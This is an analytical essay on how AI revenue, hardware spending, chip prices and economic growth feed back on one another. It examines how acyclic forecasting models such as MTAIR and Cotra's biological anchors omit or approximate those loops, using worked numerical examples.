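# Feedback between AI progress, hardware spending and economic growth, and how forecasting models without cycles handle it

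## The quantities, the loops between them, and models without cycles

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will match people at most work often depend on how much computation a developer can buy in a given year and how much such a system needs. Sales of existing AI products pay for some of the hardware, and buying hardware changes the price of chips. These quantities therefore affect each other, but many forecasting models let influence run in only one direction. In 2021, the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) acknowledged that its own model was acyclic and so handled feedback loops poorly. The project named two kinds of feedback that the model lacked. First, AI below human level might change GDP before human-level AI arrives. Second, hardware spending and hardware costs might affect each other, both through economies of scale and learning and through supply and demand.

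*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) summarizes a project that set out to map the disagreements behind arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. It describes software that can take in a probability estimate for each point of dispute. The project defines human-level AI, which it calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as machines able to do almost all the economically relevant information-processing work that people do. In the model, the arrival date of HLMI depends partly on a budget divided by a price of compute. The model omits any effect of AI's earnings on that budget, and any effect of what the budget buys on that price. The harm to a forecast depends on how large and how fast these missing effects are.

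### Six quantities and an identity

AI capability is what AI systems can do, and it has no natural unit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) mentions two common measures and says both have flaws: the time horizon of the evaluation group METR (roughly, the length of task a system can complete) and the Epoch Capabilities Index (a composite of benchmark scores). Compute is the amount of calculation available to train and run AI systems, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The price of compute is the hardware cost of a unit of calculation, and its inverse is compute per dollar. The AI budget is what companies and governments spend on compute in a year. Revenue is what customers pay for AI. Output is the value an economy produces in a year, measured as GDP for a country and gross world product for the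 world.

Company accounts give a rough idea of the size of the budget. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure (capex, spending on long-lived assets such as chips, data centres and factories) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) gives $207 billion for the same quarter. The companies' guidance for the whole year adds up to $720–740 billion. Capex only roughly measures the AI budget, since some of it goes on other things.

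Three of the quantities obey an identity:

compute bought = AI budget ÷ price of compute

This holds by definition. If the price stands still, 10% more budget buys 10% more compute; if the price also rises by 10%, the extra money buys nothing. The identity also allows a check on published figures. Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult*, a newsletter issue that summarises a research paper, gives US compute spending as $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, or growth of about 2.4 times a year. Computing capacity grew by more than 200% a year, which means that it more than tripled. Divide 2.4 by 3, and the price of a unit of compute must have fallen by roughly a fifth a year or more. (That treats purchases as growing at the same rate as installed capacity, which is only approximately right.)

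### Four loops

A feedback loop is a chain of influences that starts at a quantity and returns to it. In a reinforcing loop, a change in the quantity leads to a further change in the same direction, while in a balancing loop it leads to a change in the opposite direction. A loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of links in which a rise in one quantity causes a fall in the next, and balancing if that number is odd.

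| Loop | Path | Sign | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue loop | capability up → revenue up → AI budget up → compute up → capability up | reinforcing | months for sales, years for data centres |
| Output loop | capability up → output up → AI budget up → compute up → capability up | reinforcing | years, and longer than for the revenue loop |
| Learning loop | spending up → cumulative chip production up → price down → compute bought up → cumulative production up | reinforcing | years |
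| Scarcity loop | spending up → unmet demand up → price up → compute bought down → unmet demand down | balancing | months for prices, years for new factories |

OpenAI describes the revenue loop as the core of its business. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), writes that compute makes better models possible, better models win customers, customers bring revenue, and revenue pays for the next round of compute. As support, she reports that OpenAI's compute, measured by the electric power it draws, grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. Friar takes this as a sign that more compute would have brought in more revenue sooner. But revenue also pays for compute in her cycle, so we can't tell how strong either effect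 is just from the fact that the two rose together.

Almost all of the delay in this loop comes from hardware. Sales can grow very fast. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year before, according to the prospectus figures in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Data centres take longer to expand. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Friar wrote that companies must plan infrastructure years before they need it, while models and demand change much faster. Anthropic also has to book much of its capacity before it knows how much its customers will use. Each year's budget therefore depends on forecast revenue at least as much as on actual revenue, and spending can run well ahead of the sales that should eventually cover it.

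The loop can also slow AI progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a case where investments of hundreds of billions of dollars fail to bring in revenue. Companies may then cut spending sharply, and training compute, which has been growing fivefold a year, would grow far more slowly. Further gains in capability would have to come mostly from better algorithms.

The output loop has nearly the same shape. Cunningham and colleagues draw both loops with a single set of arrows, in which one quantity can stand for either the revenue of one AI firm or GDP. They consider it self-evident that the firm-level effect is already under way. They expect the larger economic loops to be slower, and partly for that reason leave them out when they put numbers into their model. These loops would be slower because many firms have to change how they work before output rises, and the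 extra income then has to reach the buyers of chips through profits, savings or taxes.

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* uses an example to argue for strong hardware feedback. If a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run could do the work of a human knowledge worker, it might earn $20 or even $200 an hour, and trillions of dollars would flow into chip production. The arithmetic is fine, but the example assumes AI that can already do a knowledge worker's job. MTAIR's question was about the years before that point, when an hour on a chip may be worth much less.

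In the learning loop, chip makers get better at making chips as they make more of them, so unit cost falls as cumulative production grows. This relationship is called the learning curve, or Wright's law. Economies of scale also lower unit cost, because a plant that makes more chips per year spreads its fixed costs over more units. The loop can close without gains in AI capability, since a lower price lets even a fixed budget buy more chips, which adds to cumulative production. The loop takes years, because much of the saving reaches buyers only with a new generation of chips or a new plant.

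Scarcity acts sooner. When buyers want more chips than factories can make, the price rises until some of them buy less. TechRadar's *AI server giants including HPE, Dell and more are reportedly hiking prices*, citing the Financial Times, reports that server makers went back to customers months after signing and asked for 25% to 45% more, mainly because of the cost of memory chips. Prices for servers built around graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculation, had risen by at least 20% to 30%. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* reports that some memory chips cost ten times as much as a year earlier, with no relief expected until new factories open in 2028 at the earliest.

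Scarcity holds back the amount of compute, though not necessarily the amount of money. In April 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, Microsoft planned $190 billion of capex for the year and attributed roughly $25 billion of it to dearer memory and other components. On those figures about 13% of the plan bought no additional hardware. (The total has moved since. CFO Dive reports that an accounting change brought it down to about $175 billion, and Fitzgerald's latest figure is $170 billion, after delays in capacity from outside suppliers.)

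Spending pushes the price of compute up within months and may push it down over years. A model that represents this effect as one arrow with one number will be wrong over one of those periods.

### How strong is an arrow?

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another, with other inputs held fixed. The elasticity of Y with respect to X is ∂log Y / ∂log X. If a 10% rise in chip purchases raises the price by about 5%, the elasticity of price with respect to purchases is about 0.5. The loop strength is the product of the elasticities along a loop.

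As an invented example, suppose outside money permanently raises an AI company's budget by 10%. Suppose also that the price of compute stays fixed, the budget rises in proportion to revenue, and revenue has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to compute. The extra compute raises revenue by about 5%, that revenue buys more compute, which raises revenue by about another 2.5%, and so on. With this reinforcing feedback, which has a strength of 0.5, compute ends up 21% higher, while a model without the loop would give 10%.

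If revenue is instead held fixed and the price responds to purchases, again with an elasticity of 0.5, the extra money raises the price and so buys less compute than it would have at the original price. Compute settles only about 6.6% higher. The loop strength is −0.5, because 1% more purchases raise the price by 0.5%, which reduces the compute the same budget can buy by about 0.5%.

With both loops included, the two effects cancel and compute rises by exactly 10%. A model that omits both loops would therefore be right by luck, and adding only the revenue loop would make its forecast worse. Real elasticities need not cancel, and the two loops work at different speeds. Still, we can't tell which way a missing loop biases a forecast without considering the other loops.

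### Models without cycles

An acyclic model is a set of quantities joined by arrows in which no path of arrows returns to its start. Mathematicians call this a directed acyclic graph. The quantities are its nodes, and a node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it. If the graph has finitely many nodes, at least one has no parents. Otherwise, one could follow the arrows backwards forever and would eventually return to a node already visited, which would be a cycle.

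That guaranteed starting point makes acyclic models easy to run. For example, a model might have an arrow from output to budget, and arrows from budget and price to compute. Listing the nodes as output, budget, price, compute puts parents before their children. A program can then go down the list and draw a value for each node from its probability distribution, given the values already drawn for its parents. Monte Carlo evaluation repeats this thousands of times and estimates the probability of a result as the share of runs in which it occurs.

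Suppose output is high with probability 0.3 and low otherwise. The budget is $200 billion with probability 0.8 if output is high and 0.4 if output is low; otherwise it is $100 billion. A unit of compute is equally likely to cost $1 billion or $2 billion. One run might have low output, a $200 billion budget and a price of $2 billion, which gives 100 units of compute. Over 10,000 runs, about 2,600 will give 200 units. This model is small enough to check that result by hand: (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) × 0.5 = 0.26.

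The procedure works because the probability of any full set of values splits into one factor per node:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

The bar means "given". For the four nodes above, this becomes P(output) × P(budget | output) × P(price) × P(compute | budget, price). An expert can estimate each factor without thinking about the rest of the model. This is important for a project like MTAIR, which collects estimates on dozens of disputed points.

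Output and price are exogenous in this example, meaning the modeller sets them, or their distributions, from outside the model. Budget and compute are endogenous, meaning the model determines them from their parents. Cutting a feedback loop means making a quantity in the loop exogenous with respect to the others. In the example, multiplying the budget by ten does not change the price distribution.

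Restoring the scarcity loop creates a cycle between budget and price. Budget needs an arrow to price because heavy buying makes chips more expensive, and price needs an arrow to budget because a company such as Microsoft raises its budget when components cost more. Output still has no parents, so it can be sampled first, but neither budget nor price can be sampled next because each requires the other's value.

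The factorisation also fails for a loop between budget and price. Suppose each can be high or low, and each matches the other with probability 0.9. Multiplying P(budget | price) by P(price | budget) gives 0.81 for high-high, 0.81 for low-low, and 0.01 for each mixed case. These add up to 1.64, but probabilities must add up to 1. The loop itself is sensible, but the procedure above cannot handle it as it stands. A modeller can instead solve for budget and price together, or give each period its own copy of both (time slicing).

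However, the arrows in such a diagram need not represent causes. In MTAIR, they show the direction of inference, so an arrow from A to B means that information about A changes the probability of B. Only some of the arrows are also causal. For example, one part of the model can lower the probability that human-level AI will arrive very soon, because AI would already be causing more disruption if it were close. The lack of disruption is evidence of a later arrival, not a cause of it.

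If an arrow represents only a statistical association, it can point either way, because P(A) × P(B | A) equals P(B) × P(A | B). A single arrow between budget and price can then record how often large budgets and high prices occur together, whatever produced the pattern, so an acyclic model can represent that part of a feedback loop. But predicting how doubling the budget would change the price of chips requires an arrow that represents a cause, because a record of how often the two occurred together in the past is not enough.

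## The case for forecasting from outside trends

The simplest way to treat the feedback loops is to leave them out. The forecaster projects AI spending, the price of compute and GDP over the coming decades, and treats each projection as fixed. For example, AI revenue in 2030 has no effect on the projected budget for 2031. The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. MTAIR's hardware module uses much the same approach but has more components.

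### Cotra's spending and price paths

Cotra asked when someone could first afford to train transformative AI. She pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does, including scientific research. Her condition for year t comes down to:

spending(t) × compute per dollar(t) × algorithmic efficiency(t) ≥ compute required

Spending here means the cost of computation for the most expensive training run, which is much less than a developer's whole budget. Algorithmic efficiency starts at 1 in 2020 and doubles each time better algorithms halve the computation needed for the same result. The left side is effective compute. The right side is the computation training would need with 2020 algorithms, which Cotra estimated from biological comparisons such as how much computation a human brain does.

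Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes at length Cotra's reasons for estimating that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion. Spending would have to double about every six months to reach that figure, which she thought was consistent with recent growth and with what companies like Google could afford. She expected several companies to pay a few hundred million dollars for a run that produced promising research but very little revenue.

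For the years after 2025, she worked backwards from 2040. Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash. Large technology companies were worth about ten times their cash, close to $1 trillion, and might borrow 10% to 50% of that for a project that could transform the economy. A whole project might cost two to ten times as much as its final training run. She concluded from this that a developer in 2040 would pay about $100 billion for the computation in the final training run.

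Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years means growth of 36% a year, or a doubling every 2.3 years. Cotra's text rounds this to two years, while Hadshar gives the model's input as 2.5 years. This rounding matters because over 15 years, $1 billion grows to $181 billion if it doubles every two years and to $64 billion if it doubles every 2.5 years.

Cotra also capped spending on the largest training run at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, and assumed that this GDP grows by 3% a year. She based the cap on the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of one year's US GDP, spread over five years, and Apollo, which cost about 3.6% over its four peak years. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, from the research institute Epoch AI, puts 1% of US GDP in 2021 at $233 billion. At 3% growth, the cap is about $410 billion in 2040 and $470 billion in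 2045. Spending would reach it in 2045 if it kept growing at 36% a year, but Cotra assumes that growth slows along the way, so her projection reaches the cap later. After that, spending can rise only 3% a year, regardless of how AI affects the economy.

Cotra's forecast starts compute per dollar at 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and doubles it every 2.5 years, which is growth of 32% a year. This rate was a compromise between the slower progress of 2008 to 2018, which she thought probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing, and an older, faster trend that had lasted much longer and continued through more than one change of hardware. She also expected a one-time gain of about six times from chips specialised for deep learning, and possibly more from optical computing and other new technologies. She trusted her hardware prices only to about 2040 and called them the figures most likely to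 be "knowably mistaken", because she had interviewed no hardware experts about them.

Multiplying spending by FLOP per dollar gives the size of the largest run. In 2025 it is $1 billion × 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, or 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In 2040 it is about 2.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is 6,400 times as much, because spending grows by a factor of 100 and FLOP per dollar by a factor of 64.

Cotra considered feedback when she chose the 2040 figure for spending. She expected AI companies to become a larger share of the economy if AI kept improving, which would let them borrow more. The figure includes her judgement about this revenue loop, but it stays fixed when other parts of the model change.

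### MTAIR's hardware module

MTAIR took four of its five estimates of required compute from Cotra, with minor changes, but modeled the supply of compute with separate uncertain nodes. As in Cotra's report, a budget and a price for each year determine the compute available to one project.

The price branch starts from the current cost of compute. Compute per dollar grows at an uncertain rate until an uncertain year in which Moore's law ends. (MTAIR uses the name loosely, for roughly exponential improvement in flat silicon chips.) Growth then continues at another uncertain rate, which might come from three-dimensional or optical chips, specialised hardware, atomically precise manufacturing, or improvements that AI itself makes to hardware before it reaches human level. In each later year there is some chance that growth ends. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires for erasing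 a bit, may also impose an upper bound, unless reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, gets around it. As a formula:

compute per dollar(t) = C₀ × (1 + g)^m × (1 + h)^n, up to Landauer's limit

C₀ is the starting value, g and h are the annual growth rates before and after the end of Moore's law, and m and n are the number of years each rate lasts. With invented rates of 30% a year until 2030 and 10% a year afterwards, compute per dollar in 2040 would be 27 times its 2021 level. If the later growth has a 5% chance of ending each year, it has about a 60% chance of lasting all ten years. If it stops in 2035, compute per dollar would reach only 17 times its 2021 level.

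The budget branch starts in 2021 with the cost of the most expensive AI project so far. The budget rises with AI training compute for as long as compute's rapid growth continues, which may be some years or not at all. After that, the budget generally grows at the rate of world GDP, with two exceptions. If companies race to build human-level AI, it grows to about the same share of world GDP as technology firms' research and development (R&D) budgets. If a government starts a large project, which is particularly likely in MTAIR when major governments race, it grows to about 1% of the richest country's GDP, in line with Apollo and the Manhattan Project.

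Suppose the first budget is $20 million and triples each year until 2026, then grows by 3% a year. By 2040 it is about $7 billion, or about $8 billion with 4% growth. A state project would make it roughly $400 billion. GDP growth therefore barely affects this branch, and the result depends almost entirely on how long the early boom lasts and whether a race or a state project happens. Those two events are MTAIR's substitute for the revenue loop, since only they can make the budget grow faster than the economy after the boom. However, the four largest American technology companies have planned capex of more than 2% of US GDP for 2026 without any state project, although that money covers a whole industry and much more than one training effort.

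MTAIR does not allow for lasting budget cuts. The project considered cuts plausible, especially in another "AI winter" (a slump in funding and interest), but expected budgets to recover before human-level AI arrived. That is reasonable if the only question is how much money is available in the final year, but a slump also reduces chip production and research while it lasts. In this module, a recovered budget buys as much compute as if the slump had never happened, because the price of chips does not depend on how many were made during the slump.

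### Ten probabilities in a row

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, did without trend lines for the overall forecast. They listed ten events that must all happen before AI can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004

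The first five factors are suitable algorithms, AI that learns faster than people, running costs below $25 an hour, cheap and capable robots, and a massive expansion of chip and power production. The other five are the chances of avoiding derailment by regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemics and severe depressions.

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid even when the events influence each other in a loop, but the loop makes the probabilities hard to estimate. Running costs come before mass production in the list, yet mass production might reduce running costs, so the 16% should already include worlds in which chip factories expand enormously. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated part of this objection. They assumed much faster factory construction than today's in worlds on track for such AI, and acknowledged that another order might suit some steps better. They also doubted that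 AI would speed up hardware progress much. If a strong learning loop doubled the 16% and raised the 46% to 69%, the product would still be only 1.2%, so feedback would have to affect many of the factors to overturn their conclusion.

### Why leave the loops out?

One reason to forecast from outside trends is that experts can supply the inputs one at a time, as with any acyclic model. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* describes a model that the project built from a literature review and engagement with experts.

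Outsiders' forecasts can still be poor. The tournament behind Hadshar's comparison, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, had 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, but just over 30 of them answered the questions on compute. Their median forecast for the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, which actual spending had already passed by 2023. On chip prices, one team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data.

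A stronger argument for using outside trends is that the assumptions are easy to see. Anyone who disagrees with Cotra about spending can change that one number and see how the forecast changes. Hadshar put the superforecasters' medians into Cotra's model, with spending that doubled every 8.4 years and a compute price that halved every 4.1 years. The median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090, and most of the change came from those two inputs. When the equations contain loops, it is harder to tell which assumption produced a result.

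The loops may also be too slow to matter. Suppose AI raises US growth from 3% to 5% for the 20 years from 2025. Cotra's spending ceiling in 2045 would be 47% higher. With compute per dollar growing at 32% a year and algorithmic efficiency at about 30%, the extra spending would bring any given level of effective compute forward by only about eight months. The output loop would have to be much stronger to change the forecast.

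*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra's distribution for the compute that transformative AI needs spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. On her assumptions for the years to 2040, effective compute grows about 2.3 times a year, so a tenfold larger budget brings a given level of compute forward by less than three years. A feedback loop that multiplied the budget by ten would therefore have the same effect as lowering the requirement by one order of magnitude, a small change relative to that range. Karnofsky defends the method along similar lines in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting limits on when such AI might arrive.

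I don't think this last argument works as a general defence, however.

It treats feedback as a one-off increase in the budget, but a reinforcing loop can raise the growth rate, and the effect of a higher rate accumulates. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, puts the gap at about 12 orders of magnitude. Closing it would take 33 years at growth of 2.3 times a year, but 12 years at 10.7 times a year, the retrospective's figure for actual growth in effective compute. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), two successors to Cotra's model, Tom Davidson's takeoff model and Epoch AI's GATE, kept her method for estimating the requirement but added the automation of AI research to the growth side.

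### The forecasts against the record

| Quantity | Cotra's 2020 assumption | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | about $400 million for GPT-4.5; probably over $1 billion by 2026 |
| Growth in spending on that run | 4 times a year to 2025, then about 1.4 times | about 3.4 times a year |
| Compute per dollar in 2020 | 10¹⁷ FLOP | about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Growth in compute per dollar | 32% a year | 49% a year since 2023 |
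| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | about 30% a year | about 200% a year |

The billion-dollar training run came roughly when Cotra expected, or slightly late. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost an estimated $400 million to train, about 6% of the $7 billion OpenAI spent on compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. At the same 6%, one training run would cost a little over $2 billion. This is only a rough inference, because developers divide compute differently between training, experiments and customers.

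Her growth rate after 2025 looks much too low so far. According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives spending growth of about 3.4-fold a year.

For compute per dollar, the starting value caused more error than the growth rate. Assuming annual growth of 32% instead of 49% makes the forecast about 30% too low after three years, while the starting value was too low by a factor of more than nine. Cotra corrected it in 2022. None of the errors behind it came from a missing feedback loop. She had used the V100, an older NVIDIA chip, when the A100 gave two to three times as much compute per dollar. She had used public rental prices, when large companies paid two to three times less. She had also assumed that developers used a third of a chip's capacity,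 when they had reached about half.

Cotra's forecast was furthest off on algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on one paper about image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. That is a 68% improvement a year, which she reduced because she expected slower progress on broader tasks. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image classifier had become easy. The retrospective also says that AI has barely begun to speed up its own improvement, so on its account the main error was using the wrong trend.

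A recalculation of Davidson's model supports the same conclusion. Davidson's model added feedback to Cotra's framework, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox updated the result with measured growth rates and got about 2030. The retrospective attributes the whole change to the new growth rates, but Crox had also raised his estimate of how much AI research existing systems could do. The growth rates alone moved his baseline from 2040 to late 2034.

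Feedback was a secondary reason for Cotra's August 2022 revision, which moved her median from 2050 to 2040. Her top reason was that AI might only need to automate most AI research, rather than science as a whole. Her fourth was that spending and research progress depend on other parts of the system, since profitable AI products would attract more investment in hardware and software than past trends implied. She also became a little less confident in a billion-dollar training run by 2025, because a market downturn had hit technology companies. She later gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032, but for a milestone substantially weaker than transformative AI.

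A defender of outside trends can accept all this and argue that the forecasts need only wider uncertainty. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Cotra for using single values for the price halving time and algorithmic progress instead of distributions that change over time. Distributions would have given more weight to early dates without adding any feedback to the model.

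Spending after 2025 is harder to explain without feedback. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training runs grew about threefold a year from 2009 to 2022, before AI products earned much, and that total compute spending now grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Growth has hardly accelerated, but the slowdown Cotra expected has not appeared, even though the sums are far larger. Revenue, or investors' hopes of it, may have prevented the slowdown. If the cost of a training run started at $2 billion in 2026 and tripled each year, it would reach Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP around 2031, some 14 years earlier than on her path of 36% annual growth. AI's effect on GDP would then begin to limit or extend the budget that much sooner.

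## The case for keeping an acyclic model and adding feedback indirectly

With an acyclic model, experts can estimate the inputs one at a time, and a program can evaluate the whole model in a single pass. A forecaster who thinks feedback drives AI spending can keep these advantages, because there are at least five ways to represent feedback without a cycle.

Time slicing gives each quantity a separate copy for each year, so that this year's sales can pay for next year's chips. A modeller can also merge the quantities in a loop into one node that solves their equations internally, or run the whole model repeatedly and feed its outputs back in until they stop changing. All three methods need equations for the feedback. A reduced-form trend, fitted to past data that already contain the feedback, doesn't need them, and neither does a scenario node, such as "AI boom", which moves several inputs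 together. Leaving out the equations saves a lot of work, but the model can then be wrong about what would happen if one input changed.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. They are logarithmic growth rates per year, so 0.20 means multiplication by e^0.20, or about 1.22. Compute bought equals budget divided by price, so growth in compute is growth in the budget plus the rate at which the price falls:

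budget growth = 0.20 + 0.3 × compute growth

price decline = 0.20 + 0.2 × compute growth

compute growth = budget growth + price decline

Each 0.20 stands for outside forces, such as investors' enthusiasm or advances in chip design that would have happened anyway. The 0.3 is the strength of the revenue loop, and the 0.2 is the strength of the learning loop. (A learning curve depends on cumulative production, but cumulative and annual production grow at the same rate when growth is steady.)

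Without the feedback loops, compute grows by 0.40 a year. If feedback acts within the same year, compute growth is 0.40 plus half of itself, which works out to 0.40 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.80 a year, with budgets growing by 0.44 and prices falling by 0.36. If feedback takes a year and growth starts at 0.40, growth is 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.60 the next year and keeps rising towards 0.80.

If scarcity also pushes the price up by 0.3 for each unit of compute growth, the combined loop strength falls from 0.5 to 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.2. Compute then grows by 0.40 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 0.50.

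| Treatment of feedback | Compute growth per year | Compute after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Loops cut | 0.40 | 7 times |
| Revenue and learning, one-year lag | 0.60, 0.70, 0.75, 0.775, 0.7875 | 37 times |
| Revenue and learning, same year | 0.80 | 55 times |
| Revenue, learning and scarcity, same year | 0.50 | 12 times |

If all three loops exist, a model that omits them forecasts about 40% too little compute after five years, while one that includes only the two reinforcing loops forecasts 4.5 times too much.

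### A copy for each year

Time slicing turns a loop into a chain. Compute bought in 2026 affects the budget for 2027, which affects compute bought in 2027, which affects the budget for 2028. No path of arrows returns to its start, because nothing in 2027 can affect 2026.

A Bayesian network is an acyclic model with a probability distribution for each node given its parents. Time slicing repeats the same quantities in every period, producing a dynamic Bayesian network, which the textbook chapter *Sequential Probability Models* calls a dynamic belief network. Each quantity's parents lie in the same period or the one before, and the arrows within a period must not form a cycle. Repeating the quantities also helps when new measurements arrive. A Bayesian network uses a measurement to revise its estimates of related quantities, but Landscape Logic's *Dynamics & feedback* explains that this updating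 can't deal with feedback. One remedy it examines is adding variables for time.

Stock-and-flow models use the same device. A stock is an amount that builds up or runs down, such as the number of chips installed, and flows are the additions and removals per period. Welch, in *Making the Case for Using Analytica® for System Dynamics Modeling*, shows the method with a population of 1,000 people and steps of a quarter of a year. Births and deaths depend on the current population, while the population depends on its own previous value and on the previous quarter's births and deaths. For AI hardware, the equation would be:

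chips installed(t) = chips installed(t−1) + purchases(t−1) − retirements(t−1)

Every term on the right belongs to an earlier period, so the program can always calculate the left side. Simulation models of AI progress consist of many equations like this.

MTAIR built its model in Analytica, a modelling program that did not prevent it from including feedback. According to Analytica's *Error Messages/41035*, the program normally rejects a cycle because it would lead to an infinite loop, but accepts one that has a time delay somewhere along it. The modeller writes the delay with a function called Dynamic, and the delayed link appears in the diagram as a gray arrow. *Simple influence diagram*, by Analytica's maker Lumina, gives an example in which a marketing budget raises market share, which raises revenue, which pays for the next marketing budget. The revenue loop has the same structure, with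 spending on chips in place of marketing.

The modeller still has to choose the length of the delay. In the example, a two-year lag gives 29 times as much compute after five years, a one-year lag gives 37 times, and a three-month lag gives 49 times, compared with 55 times when feedback acts within the same year. The choice makes a considerable difference, but even a two-year lag gives about half the same-year result, while cutting the loops gives about an eighth. If the loop strengths are about right, a forecaster can do far better with a rough delay than with no feedback.

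A loop needs a delay on only one arrow. Putting a one-year lag on every arrow by default would be a mistake, because the delays add up and a loop with four arrows would take four years to close. *A Modified Bayesian Network to Handle Cyclic Causal Network*, which concerns the diagnosis of rare events, measures how much information flows along each arrow and delays the weakest one, on the grounds that a weak cause takes some time to show an effect. That rule suits AI spending badly, and the delay should instead go where construction takes time. The link from budget to compute is very strong, since a 10% larger budget buys exactly 10% more compute at a given price, but it takes years when the money has to go into new data centres.

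### What MTAIR would have needed

MTAIR's nodes for budget, price and compute already have a value for each year, but none of these values depends on the model's results for earlier years.

To add the revenue loop, the project would have had to calculate each budget from the previous one:

budget(t) = budget(t−1) × outside growth × [compute(t−1) ÷ compute(t−2)]^0.3

The exponent is the elasticity from the worked example, and "outside growth" is e^0.20. The price would need a similar equation that includes the learning effect. Analytica's *Dynamic* describes the syntax, in which a variable's name followed by [Time − 1] refers to its value one period earlier. The function also accepts starting values for the first few periods, which this equation needs because it uses values from two years earlier.

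These lines would take an afternoon to write, but deciding what they should refer to is harder. MTAIR's budget and compute nodes describe a single project trying to build human-level AI, while the price of chips depends on what the whole industry buys. A learning or scarcity loop would therefore need another node for the industry's purchases and an assumption about the project's share of them.

Feedback through GDP would have required an even larger change to the model. The hardware module takes one average growth rate for world GDP, and the modules that use its results estimate when human-level AI will arrive, but not how much useful work AI does each year before then. The project would have needed a new part of the model to estimate that work before it could add an arrow from AI to GDP.

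Adding a separate learning loop would also change what the existing inputs mean. An expert who estimates how fast compute per dollar will grow is probably thinking of past growth, which includes whatever learning came from large purchases. With the loop, the expert would have to estimate growth without that learning. No published series shows this, because chip makers were learning throughout. MTAIR's price branch has a further overlap, since its growth rate after the end of Moore's law can already include hardware improvements made by AI.

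These are reasons for a small project to postpone the feedback loops, especially one that was still focused on mapping disagreements and had not yet collected most of its numbers. They don't show that an acyclic model can't include feedback. With lagged arrows, the model could still have been computed in a single pass, and the project could have kept most of its existing work.

### Prices within the year, and profits in the future

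Time slicing works badly when two quantities adjust to each other within one period. Memory chip orders and prices do this within months, so they would still form a cycle in a model with one value per year. Analytica's *Error Messages/41148* states that a variable's value may depend on its own value at an earlier time, but not at the same time.

The modeller can delay the price effect by a year, but this creates a false cycle of boom and slump. Suppose scarcity is the only loop and has a strength of −0.3. Compute normally grows by 0.40 ÷ 1.3, or 0.31 a year. Then a rush of investment adds 0.40 to budget growth for one year. If prices respond in the same year, compute grows by 0.62 that year and 0.31 the next. If prices respond a year late, compute grows by 0.71, then 0.19, then 0.34. The model shows a slump that would not have happened, because the delayed price rise affects buyers after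 the rush has ended.

Total growth over the first two years is nearly the same with the immediate response (0.92) and the delayed one (0.90). The error is therefore small for a forecast about 2040 but serious for one about next year. Quarterly steps would reduce it, but they would require 80 copies of every node over 20 years and elasticities that describe responses within a quarter, for which there is less evidence.

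Companies order data centres because of revenue they expect years later, and that revenue depends partly on the data centres. These expected returns cause a different problem, because the arrow from future revenue to present spending points backwards in time. Analytica's *Time index details* requires a lag to be positive because an expression can't use values that the program has not yet calculated.

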